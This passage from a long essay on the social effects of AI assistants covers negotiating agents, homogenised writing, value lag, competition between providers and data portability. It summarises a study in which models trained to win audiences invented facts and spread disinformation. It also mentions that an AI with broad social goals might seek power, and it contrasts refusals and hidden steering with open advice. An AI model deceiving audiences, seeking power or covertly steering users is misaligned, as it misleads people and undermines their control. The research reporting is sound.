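Ana and Ben may also behave differently if they expect to bargain again. Let *p* be the chance that each round is followed by another, and suppose that each person stays fair until the other turns aggressive, then is aggressive in every later round. Staying fair is worth an average total of 3/(1 − *p*). Turning aggressive is worth 4 now and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Staying fair is at least as good if *p* is 0.5 or more, which is probably true for two sisters arranging their mother's care but probably not for two strangers haggling over a sofa.

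Users also have to be able to recognise a fair agent. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, describes the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers would pay $14,000 for a reliable car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, and sellers want at least those amounts. If buyers can't tell which is which and think each equally likely, they might offer $12,000. Owners of reliable cars won't accept that, so buyers can only get defective ones. For the same reason, people who would gladly deal with a fair agent may treat every agent as aggressive. A trustworthy label might solve this without banning anything.

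Stafford takes his version from *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006), in which Tom Slee argues that people's free choices can be bad for all of them. Stafford also mentions a hostile review by the economist Alex Tabarrok. As Stafford reads it, Tabarrok's main criticism was that Slee left out much of what economists know about avoiding such outcomes.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many apparently used the platforms partly because it was unpleasant to be the only one who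 didn't.

This result probably applies best to uses of AI in which people compete. A student who would rather write her own essays may use an assistant because her classmates do and the teacher grades them against one another. The result probably applies much less to someone who talks to an assistant about his grief, because he gets the same comfort whether or not his neighbours do. A programmer whose assistant fixes a bug would still have working code if nobody else used AI. Researchers could test the classroom case by asking students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI help for a term, first if they alone gave it up and then if the whole class did.

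### Drifting apart or becoming alike

Some critics worry that personal assistants will divide people by agreeing with each of them. Others worry that a few widely used models will make everyone think and write alike. Researchers have found some evidence for both.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, 2024) compared people researching controversial topics through ordinary web search with people using a conversational AI. The AI users asked more questions that favoured their existing views, and an AI that shared their opinions strengthened this tendency. But in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbots didn't make people more extreme, although chatbots told to validate people's politics did. The risk of fragmentation therefore seems to depend on how many people get an unusually agreeable assistant, whether they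 set it up that way or their provider does.

The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is more direct. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some short-story writers get ideas from an AI. Readers judged these stories more creative and more enjoyable, but the stories were more similar to one another. The researchers compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains while the range of stories shrinks.

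Changing provider may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models offered some version of "time is a river". Shared models could also influence opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated model.

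Similarity can be costly even when it comes from better advice. Suppose a mother's care will cost £1,000 a week, and three relatives guess £700, £900 and £1,400. Their average is exactly right, because their errors cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, and it tells them £900. Nobody's guess has become worse and two have become much better, but the average is now £100 too low. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this effect, which follows from the formula in the bluntness example, with the true cost in place of the default:

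squared error of the average guess = average squared error − variance of the guesses

In hundreds of pounds, the relatives' average squared error was originally (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or about 8.7. The variance of their estimates was the same, so the error of their average was zero. With the assistant, the average squared error and the error of the average are both 1. The average's loss of accuracy matters only if people pool their judgements, as juries, markets and voters do in different ways.

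AI assistants could make people more alike in some respects and further apart in others. Two cousins' assistants might suggest the same jokes for a wedding speech but tell each cousin that the other's politics are foolish. Preventing these two effects calls for opposite policies on personalisation. Giving users more control should make assistants' answers more varied but also make disagreement easier to avoid. A provider that restricts personalisation to prevent fragmentation should therefore acknowledge that it may be making people more alike. Some measures would avoid this conflict, such as having an assistant offer several good answers to a contested question.

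### Assistants that hold on to old values

Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of another systemic effect. Each simulated person has values and an assistant with its own estimate of them. The norms that would serve people best depend on current conditions and change over time. People learn from experience and from their neighbours, but their assistants pull them back towards the values they used to hold.

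For a single user and steadily changing norms, the model gives:

lag behind the norms = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

Here *v* is how fast the norms change, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences her, and *λ* is how fast it updates its estimate of her values. With the researchers' standard settings, *v* is 0.002, *w* is 0.05, and *α* and *λ* are both 0.1. The lag is then 0.08, twice the 0.04 it would be without the assistant's influence. If *α* rises to 0.4, the lag becomes 0.2.

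The user might not notice the assistant holding her back, because the distance between her values and its estimate of them settles at *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, however strongly it influences her. A more influential assistant can therefore hold her back further without seeming any more out of date. Sycophancy could hide even a large gap. With the standard settings, a person whose assistant is 0.5 away from her values has a 29 per cent chance of using it, or 78 per cent if sycophancy hides four fifths of the squared gap.

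These individual effects can spread when norms depend partly on what people already value. Tomašev and colleagues call the result "double stagnation", because assistants slow changes in their users' values, which then slows changes in norms. Suppose institutions move towards people's values as fast as people learn from experience. In the model, norms then change at half the speed they would if people's values didn't affect them. Adding assistants with the standard settings cuts the speed to a third, and raising *α* to 0.4 cuts it to a sixth. Even a person who never used AI would live under the slower-changing norms.

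In the model, different groups can also become too alike. Suppose one person's circumstances suit a value of +1 and her only neighbour's suit −1. If each is influenced as much by the other as by her own circumstances, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If social influence is overwhelming, both end up at 0, which suits neither. In the basic model, this convergence comes from social influence, not from the assistants. But in an extended version, values chosen by the AI's developer pull groups together even when social influence is weak.

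All of this is theory and simulation, and nobody has measured how large *α* is for a real assistant. The conclusion that more influence is always worse also depends largely on the assumption that the assistant only pulls people towards their past. A real assistant might tell a retired engineer about changes at work that he would otherwise have missed. Lagging behind changing norms isn't always bad, either. If a country were turning against a minority, an assistant that reminded people of their older, kinder values would do good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

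One of their remedies is to weaken the assistant's influence when its user has fallen behind the norms. That requires somebody to decide which norms she ought to follow, which is the kind of judgement liberals don't want a provider to make. Having the assistant update its picture of her faster would be less contentious, because the provider needs to know only what she values now. Raising *λ* to 0.4, with *α* back at 0.1, cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.05. However, the researchers warn that very fast updates could make the system unstable.

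### Should an assistant also be a good citizen?

The research organisation Forethought thinks an AI should sometimes help people other than its user without being asked. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* compares this to a lorry driver who stops at a car crash even though stopping will make him late. An AI helping to design a housing development might point out a flood risk and suggest better drainage. An AI giving financial advice might mention that a client could leave money to charity. Forethought accepts that this may make the AI slightly less helpful to its user.

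Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* makes the main argument, which is that a modest effect in one conversation could become enormous across hundreds of millions of them. It describes a hypothetical AI that manages a company's logistics and notices suspicious orders of DNA samples and laboratory equipment going to one address. If the developer has trained the AI only to do its job, it does nothing with this information.

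Forethought recognises that companies could use such training to impose their own values or to sway public opinion on regulation. It wants them to publish what they train their AIs to do and to keep to uncontroversial aims. Companies could identify those aims by asking users how they want AI to behave in everyone's conversations, not just their own. This would suit Ana and Ben, who each want an aggressive agent for themselves but would both ask for fair agents if the question covered both.

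An AI with broad social goals might also try to gain power to achieve them, or its developer might mistake dangerous behaviour for good citizenship. Forethought therefore prefers narrow habits, such as pointing out large risks, and would rank them below rules against deception and sabotage. It reads Claude's constitution as allowing a limited amount of such behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the edition Forethought quotes, is stricter and forbids the model from directly trying to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to.

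The strongest reply comes from Mill's argument with the United Kingdom Alliance, which wanted to ban the sale of alcohol. Its secretary claimed that the trade violated his social rights by causing disorder and weakening the society around him. Mill thought this principle was monstrous because it could justify any violation of liberty. An AI provider could use the same reasoning to refuse a novelist a cynical ending because cynicism erodes trust, or to talk a woman out of divorce because stable families benefit everyone. Asking all users what they want wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a majority can agree on something that treats a minority badly.

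But this reply is much weaker against most of Forethought's own examples. The planner who hears about the flood risk knows more and can still ignore the advice. An AI that refused to finish the plans, or quietly changed them, would take the decision away from him. A liberal can therefore welcome a good deal of brief, open advice about other people's interests and still object, on the same grounds, to refusals and hidden steering.

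### Which harms justify a limit?

Limits on users' choices are easier to defend when the harm is large and direct, the evidence for it is good, and no narrower remedy would work.

The size of an effect on other people is hard to judge because a small effect on each of 300 million people can add up to a large total. The benefits of choice add up in the same way. If a setting gives each user 2 points of benefit and does 1 point of harm to other people, the total benefit is still twice the total harm when 300 million people use it. Wider use can make a setting harmful overall if the harm grows faster than the number of users, as it might if stories became so similar that readers lost interest in all of them.

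Total welfare can also rise when one person is badly harmed. If an altered photograph raises the welfare of a hundred people by 1 point each and lowers that of the woman in it by 60, the total still rises by 40. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show mathematically how developers could choose a model that maximises total welfare while limiting any individual's or group's loss. A limit of 10 points would rule out the photograph. But they measure gains and losses relative to picking at random between two responses, while the woman would presumably compare the picture with being left alone. Their results also assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, and someone still has to choose the limit.

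How directly a user's choice harms someone else depends on how many people make a decision between the choice and the harm, and on whether the victim can respond. The harm can become more direct as assistants do more by themselves. A partisan draft reaches the sister only if the woman approves it, but an agent that answered the sister's messages unsupervised could send one without the woman's approval.

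The evidence should be about what a provider could reasonably have known at the time. Großmann notes that courts are supposed to judge negligence this way, and he warns against calling an AI misaligned just because something later went wrong. A severe enough danger can justify acting on weaker evidence, so a provider needn't wait for proof before refusing to help make a bomb. An untested model of how norms change justifies doing research but doesn't justify removing users' settings.

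| User's choice | Harm to others | Evidence | Narrower remedy than removing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised pictures of real people | Severe and direct | Millions of public images and complaints from victims | Block these edits and leave other image tools alone |
| Aggressive negotiating agent | Direct, and depends on what is at stake | A constructed game, and experiments on social media | Label agents reliably, or require fairness on both sides |
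| Assistant that takes the user's side | Usually modest, and depends on what the user does | Experiments on what people say they will do | Mention once that it has heard only half the story |
| Writing with the same few models | Small for each text, perhaps large in total | Experiments on stories and comparisons of models | Offer several different drafts |
| Assistant that relies on old values | Unknown and very indirect | Theory and simulation | Update its picture of the user more often |

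The pictures are the only case here in which a provider should refuse outright, and it can do so without restricting its other image tools. The woman in the quarrel could keep an assistant that takes her side if it reminded her once that it had heard only her account. If she wanted it to send her sister replies she hadn't read, the provider would have a better reason to require her to approve each one.

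## Does competition between AI providers give users what they want?

A user who wants an assistant that reminds her of the other side of a quarrel can switch providers if a rival offers one. But every provider may have goals of its own, such as selling a sponsor's products, so she might only exchange one bias for another. Two mathematical papers show that competition can sometimes make biased providers serve their users well anyway. An experiment on models trained to win over an audience is less encouraging.

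### When rivals' biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model a user who has to make a decision but lacks information that AI providers have. One example is a doctor who seeks advice from AI systems, each backed by a drug company that wants her to prescribe its products. Providers in the model care about what the user does and gain nothing merely from being consulted.

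Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond at any point in a conversation, much as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows these rules, picks the provider whose rule would help her most on average, and acts on what she learns. Collina and colleagues then look for Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

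Write *U* for how good an outcome is for the user, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on for how good it is for each provider. The theorem requires that some set of weights, none of them negative, and some constant *c* make this roughly true for every action she might take, whatever the facts turn out to be:

*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *c* ≈ *U*

No single provider has to share a user's goals, provided that some mix of the providers' goals matches them. For example, a doctor might use AI models from drug companies that each favor their own drug. If every relevant company takes part, averaging their goals favors every drug equally, which leaves the doctor's aim of finding the best treatment.

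Suppose a woman has to translate a batch of contracts and values accuracy and low cost equally. One provider cares only about accuracy and the other only about low cost, so her goals are an equal mix of theirs. Both providers know about four decent methods. She can't tell these from the many useless ones without advice.

| Method | Accuracy | Low cost | Her score (average) | Hours using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
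| Specialist | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Bargain | 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Drawn-out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

If each provider recommends its own favourite, the user gets 6 from either. Suppose she chooses the accuracy provider and uses Specialist. The low-cost provider then scores 2, but it can raise its score to 8 by recommending Balanced, which also persuades her to switch. The accuracy provider can't win her back with Specialist. She ends up with the best method, although neither provider set out to give it to her.

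The proof works the same way. Suppose the providers are at an equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to the advice a perfectly aligned model would give. Then that advice would neither improve accuracy nor lower the cost. Her score is the average of the two, so it wouldn't rise either, and she must already be doing as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. If the weighted mix of the providers' goals misses hers by up to ε, she can fall short by up to 2ε, because the error can affect both sides of the comparison. Both results hold even if she doesn't know the weights.

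### When every provider profits from her time

Now suppose that both providers also gain a point for every hour she spends using AI, whichever assistant she uses, perhaps because she will then rely on AI for other work. She puts no value on those hours. With *A* for accuracy, *L* for low cost and *T* for time, any mix of the providers' goals is:

*w*(*A* + *T*) + (1 − *w*)(*L* + *T*) = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*L* + *T*

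The mix contains all of *T* whatever *w* is, so the condition fails. The drug companies' biases cancelled out because they favoured different drugs, but these two providers are biased in the same direction. Adding a third provider that also profited from her time wouldn't help.

Drawn-out is now worth 7 + 5 = 12 to each provider, and Balanced is worth only 9. If both recommend Drawn-out, she gets 7, and neither has any reason to offer her Balanced, which is worth 8 to her. But if both were already recommending Balanced, neither could move her to Drawn-out on its own. The profit from time would also do no harm here if an hour were worth less than a quarter of a point to the providers, because either would then gain by switching from Drawn-out to Balanced.

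It also matters whose assistant she spends the time with. If each provider profited only from hours with its own assistant, the provider she hadn't chosen would get 7 when she used Drawn-out, and could get 9 by winning her over with Balanced. Competition for customers would then give her the best method, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. But she would have to recognise that Balanced was better for her, and people don't always do so in time.

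### Many users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It compares two cases. In the first, providers can use a different conversation rule for each user, as an assistant with memories might. In the second, they must use the same rule for everyone, as happens when anybody can download a model.

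The condition now is that each provider's goals divide into separate parts, one for each user's decision, and that each user's goals are roughly a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. If this holds and providers can personalise, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had the information all the providers share. Without personalisation, users can do much worse.

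This version of their counterexample adds a story. Mia and Tom are looking for funding, and out of 100 grants, the same one is right for both of them. Applying for the right grant is worth 1 point to each of them, applying for a wrong one is worth 0, and not applying is worth 0.05 because it saves effort. Two providers know which grant is right. One gains 1 point if Mia applies for the right grant and 2 points if Tom doesn't apply for any. The other gains 1 point if Tom applies for the right grant and 2 points if Mia doesn't apply for any.

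If the providers must tell everyone the same thing, helping Mia also means helping Tom. The provider that wants Mia to succeed would gain 1 point and lose 2, so it keeps quiet, and so does the other. A random guess is worth only 0.01 on average, so neither Mia nor Tom applies, and each gets 0.05 instead of 1. (If both providers were already naming the right grant, neither would gain by going quiet, so silence is a possible outcome but not an inevitable one.)

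With personalisation, one provider can tell Mia without telling Tom, and the other can tell Tom without telling Mia. Each provider gains a point by doing so, but when both do it, each ends up with 1 point instead of the 2 it had when both kept quiet. Mia and Tom get 1 point each. The providers are now in the same position as Ana and Ben with their aggressive agents, and their users benefit.

This argument for personalisation holds even if users choose their settings badly, but it depends on competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single adviser who can send private messages can exploit each listener separately.

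Providers that can't personalise can still serve everyone under the stronger condition that each provider's goals are roughly a weighted mix of its users' goals. Neither provider in the grant example meets this condition, since each gains when somebody goes without. There must also be either one rule that suits all users, such as telling everybody everything, or enough time in the conversation for the model to first ask what kind of user it is talking to. Even then, a new user can make this fail, because a provider that wants to keep her uninformed may withhold information from everyone. With personalisation, her arrival doesn't weaken the guarantee for existing users.

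### How likely are the conditions to hold?

If every provider tried to match a user's goals and missed at random, the providers' goals might average out to the user's. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many independent attempts would be enough. For a decision with three options and three possible states of the world, 295 models would give a 95 per cent chance that the average is within 0.1 of the user's goals on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is cautious, so fewer might do. But only a handful of companies train the leading assistants, and their errors aren't independent. Averaging can't remove an error that every model shares, and all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested for sycophancy leaned towards the user's side.

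The researchers also tested how well mixes of models match people's views. They gave a model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, then compared its ratings with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted mix of these 100 versions had about 75 per cent less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single version. Mixes of language models also matched survey answers better than any single model. In the tests with many users, the stronger condition fitted 30 to 40 per cent less closely, and very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to match.

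These results about opinions are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about commercial goals. The researchers treated a model's ratings or answers as its provider's goals, which left out anything like profit from users' time.

The theorems also assume that the user knows her own goals and acts on them. The job applicant would reward a flattering provider if she chose on the night but a candid one if she chose a week earlier, and providers would compete to offer whichever she rewarded. The user also has to judge correctly how much each provider helps her. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues couldn't do this until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

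For competition to give a user what she wants, she must be able to compare several providers and leave her current one, which is harder if leaving means losing a year of accumulated context. The providers must also take account of their rivals. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's goals are exactly the sum of the lawyers' goals. But if each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge reaches the right verdict only two times in three, which is no better than convicting every defendant without hearing either lawyer. If each lawyer plans with the other in mind, the judge can always reach the right verdict.

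Finally, the model assumes that each user's welfare depends on her own action and the state of the world, not on what other users do. It therefore doesn't cover cases like Ana and Ben's. Providers competing for Ana's business would try to offer her the most effective aggressive agent, and Ben would be worse off as a result.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to beat a competitor. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

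For each training item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to produce more messages like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, and models trained this way usually won more often. GPT-4o checked the test messages for false or misleading claims. Humans reviewed 100 of its verdicts across all the kinds of harm in the study and agreed with 88.

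The table shows results for the second version of the training. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
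| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model said a protective watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign language and posts encouraging harmful behaviour also increased.

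El and Zou's headline figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation. This was Qwen's increase on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

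Deception also doesn't seem to explain most of the success. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. But misleading pitches became only about 0.3 percentage points more common, so most of the extra wins must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The researchers didn't report results for a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which might have produced some of the falsehoods too.

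El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and similar details rather than by biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average and populist language by 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The size and even the direction of the effect therefore seem to depend on the audience.

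This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the user knows how each provider's answers relate to the truth, so a provider can't win her over by inventing a detail. But El and Zou's audience judged the messages without checking them against the original product descriptions or articles. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognize fabrications and punish them.

The experiment also separates the person using the AI from the people it affects. A seller who wants more sales gets them, while shoppers are misled by the invented claim about silicone. The situation is somewhat different when an assistant competes for its own user's approval, and people don't seem to want ever more flattery. But users can keep approving of an invented fact for as long as nobody checks it.

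## What makes it hard to switch from one AI system to another?

The theorems about competition assume that users can change provider freely. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain what happens when leaving is harder. Hirschman asked what makes a declining company improve. Its customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money. Managers learn what is wrong from complaints, and they have more reason to listen if the person complaining could go elsewhere. Loyal customers leave later and complain more, which gives the company time to recover. But if customers stay only because they can't leave, the company can ignore them without losing their business.

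Hirschman also warned that exit can fail to make companies improve, even when customers are free to leave. If every company has the same fault, they may swap unhappy customers, and none has to change. And if the customers who care most about quality leave first, the company loses its best critics. Suppose only people with some technical skill could take their data out of an AI assistant. The provider might then face less pressure than if everyone were stuck, because the people most able to complain effectively would have left.

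### When a worthwhile move doesn't happen

Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $3 a month more to a user than her current one, and she would use it for a year. Moving would take $25 worth of effort today. The gain is 12 × $3 = $36, so she should move. But if present bias makes her halve all future benefits, she values the gain at $18 and stays. With these figures, anyone who values future benefits at less than about 70 per cent of their full worth will stay.

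She may sincerely intend to move later. When she considers moving next month, the benefit and the effort are both in the future, so she halves both and gets 0.5 × (36 − 25) = $5.50, which makes moving look worthwhile. But when next month arrives, the effort is immediate, and she puts off moving again.

The same figures determine how much worse than its rivals an assistant can be before a user leaves. A user who gives the future its full weight will put up with an assistant that is worse by up to 25 / 12, or about $2.08 a month. One who halves future benefits will put up with twice that. In the original example, cutting the effort of moving to $15 would be enough to make this second user leave, since she values the benefits of moving at $18.

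Staying is sometimes reasonable. If the rival were worth only $2 a month more, the year's gain of $24 wouldn't justify the effort of switching. The user also has to guess how good the rival is. A free trial helps, but the rival lacks the year of history she has with her current assistant, so it will probably look worse than it would after a proper move.

### What an assistant has learned

*The Memory Walled Garden* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) distinguishes an assistant's memory profile, a list of recorded facts such as the user's preferred programming language, from the chat history, which is everything the user and assistant have discussed. At the time, ChatGPT reportedly added both the saved facts and the user's messages from roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations to each new chat. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) calls the result a "context flywheel",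 because each conversation improves the assistant's answers, which leads people to use it more and tell it more.

Users deliberately write little of their memory profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all, and ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of these without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

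About 28 per cent of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52 per cent described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or goal. One recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because he had limited access to doctors. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on personal data, but 93 per cent on states of mind. The 80 users were mostly men, recruited through a website for paid research, so the percentages may not hold for everyone.

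Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what users said. By their definition, this figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, which would include very common words. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's messages, which is more informative.

| Support for the memory | Example | Share |
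|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | She asks for help with a job interview, and ChatGPT notes that she is preparing for one | 77% |
| Reasonable inference | He asks for cheap meals that give him energy, and ChatGPT notes that he wants more energy from his diet | 14% |
| Weak | He asks for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT notes that he likes Nirvana | 5% |
| None found | ChatGPT notes a name that may have come from an uploaded file the judge couldn't see | 4% |

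A user who switches can therefore retype much of what her assistant has stored about her, if she remembers saying it. The assistant's inferences about her are harder to replace because she may not know they exist. However, a rival with access to her chats could make its own inferences, and the new profile would be similar to the old one but not identical. Dash and colleagues tried to reproduce ChatGPT's memories by giving freely available models the same conversations. After training on examples from only five users, the best model scored 0.70 for similarity of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match.

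### Other things that keep people where they are

Chat exports have been awkward to use. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their conversations, but each company has its own format. The Social Science Research Council notes that OpenAI recommended uploading an old export to an ordinary chat, which can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. Format may matter less from now on. Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* points out that an AI system might accept a file in any format and work out what it means. (The initiative is an organisation that works with technology companies to make personal data easier to move.)

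Projects and connected tools are harder to move. Someone who uses an assistant to sort her email and book appointments has given it permissions, corrected its mistakes and perhaps taught it which clients to answer first. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) says the data that customises such agents can be much richer than a chat history, and that it is much less clear what this data consists of. Bundling also makes switching harder. Moure and colleagues note that Google has built Gemini into its office software and Microsoft has done the same with Copilot, so a teacher who prefers another assistant may have to copy text between it and her documents.

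A preinstalled assistant has an advantage before the user has told it anything. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android phones, and Google has reserved several of Android's most useful features almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase when the screen is off, or open a food app in the background and order dinner. A rival the user installs can't do these things, even if it gives better answers.

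The owner of a popular platform can also keep rivals off it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity used to answer messages on WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, Meta changed its terms on 15 October 2025 to ban general-purpose assistants, immediately for new ones and from 15 January 2026 for those already there. Meta's own assistant stayed, and users in Turkey couldn't remove its icon.

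Finally, some people are attached to the assistant they have, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. An export can include personal details, such as the name of a user's dog or the story of her divorce, but the assistant's way of talking about them comes largely from the model, which the provider keeps. If she misses how the old assistant talked, transferring her data won't bring that back.

### What the import tools carry

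Two large providers made moving easier in March 2026. On 2 March, Anthropic announced that Claude's memory was available on its free plan and that users could import memories from other assistants. A user gets a summary of what her old assistant knows about her and pastes it into Claude. ETV Bharat's *Tired Of ChatGPT?* (2026) advises against pasting long, unsorted chat logs and suggests asking Claude afterwards what it has stored. Users can also upload individual conversations to a Claude project, and can export their Claude memories at any time.

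Google's tool, announced on 26 March, imports the conversations themselves. Gemini users can upload a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes from ChatGPT or Claude, then search and continue their old chats, but images and files generated in the old service don't transfer. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now accepts chat files from other services too. OpenAI lets people export their chats, but the Data Transfer Initiative's September survey of progress mentions no import tool from the company. It mentions only a post in OpenAI's developer forum about the value of portable memory, which got no traction.

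A summary written by the old assistant is short enough for the user to read and correct, but it might leave out something the user would have kept. A complete history omits less, but few people will reread a year of conversations before uploading them. Neither method reconnects a calendar or transfers permission to send email.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory to help people choose which conversations to take to a new AI service. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces an edited file for the new service. It matches keywords and simple patterns, so it would probably catch "diagnosis" but could miss someone saying that he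 hadn't got out of bed for a week. Users also have to install the programming language Python and go through conversations one at a time. The group presents the tool as a demonstration for AI companies to learn from.

The Data Transfer Initiative is working on a standard format for AI conversations. Its *AI & Data Portability* describes a specification that covers messages, context and metadata (details such as when someone sent a message). If providers adopted it, a rival could tell which lines the user wrote and in what order without guessing. The standard would help less if AI can already interpret nearly any file, but guessing is riskier with a year of someone's medical questions than with her favourite recipes.

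### Copies and live connections

All of these tools provide data portability, so a user can take her data from one service and use it in another, but the copy isn't updated afterward. If she moves her chats to Gemini on Monday and tells ChatGPT on Tuesday that she has a new job, Gemini won't have that information. Interoperability would let the two systems keep exchanging information, so she could use both or leave either without making another copy.

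The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed and anyone may use for free, is a shared set of rules by which an AI application requests information or actions from an outside service. Without such rules, connecting 5 assistants to 20 services, such as a calendar or a file store, could take 5 × 20 = 100 separate pieces of software. With them, each assistant and each service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 25 pieces. A user could then change assistants and give the new one access to the same calendar. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 compatible servers by August 2025, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol.

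Each service still chooses whether to take part and what to make available. The AI companies have been reluctant to share what their assistants remember. The Social Science Research Council examined five memory services built on the protocol and found that none could use a person's saved ChatGPT or Claude conversations. It argued that nothing technical prevented this and that OpenAI and Anthropic should offer live access to their assistants' memories, with the user's permission. A programmer could then let a coding tool read what she had discussed with ChatGPT about the same project.

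Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes storing what assistants remember about a person outside the assistants themselves. Under its Human Context Protocol, a person would control a lasting store of information about herself and share parts of it according to the recipient's role, the purpose and her consent. She might let a tutoring assistant see which subjects she finds difficult but not what she has said about her sister. To change tutors, she would withdraw the old assistant's access and give the new one access to the same information.

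The lab also argues that today's personalisation relies on short-term behaviour, which poorly reflects people's goals and long-term intentions. A store that people wrote themselves could hold their considered preferences instead, but only if they took the time to write them. People might also become as dependent on whoever ran the store as they are now on their assistant's provider.

### What the law requires

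Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company in a format that computers can read. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. People can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company, which it must do where technically feasible. *A turning point for AI portability*, from the Data Transfer Initiative, reports that direct transfer has mostly not happened and casts doubt on whether companies can still plausibly call it infeasible.

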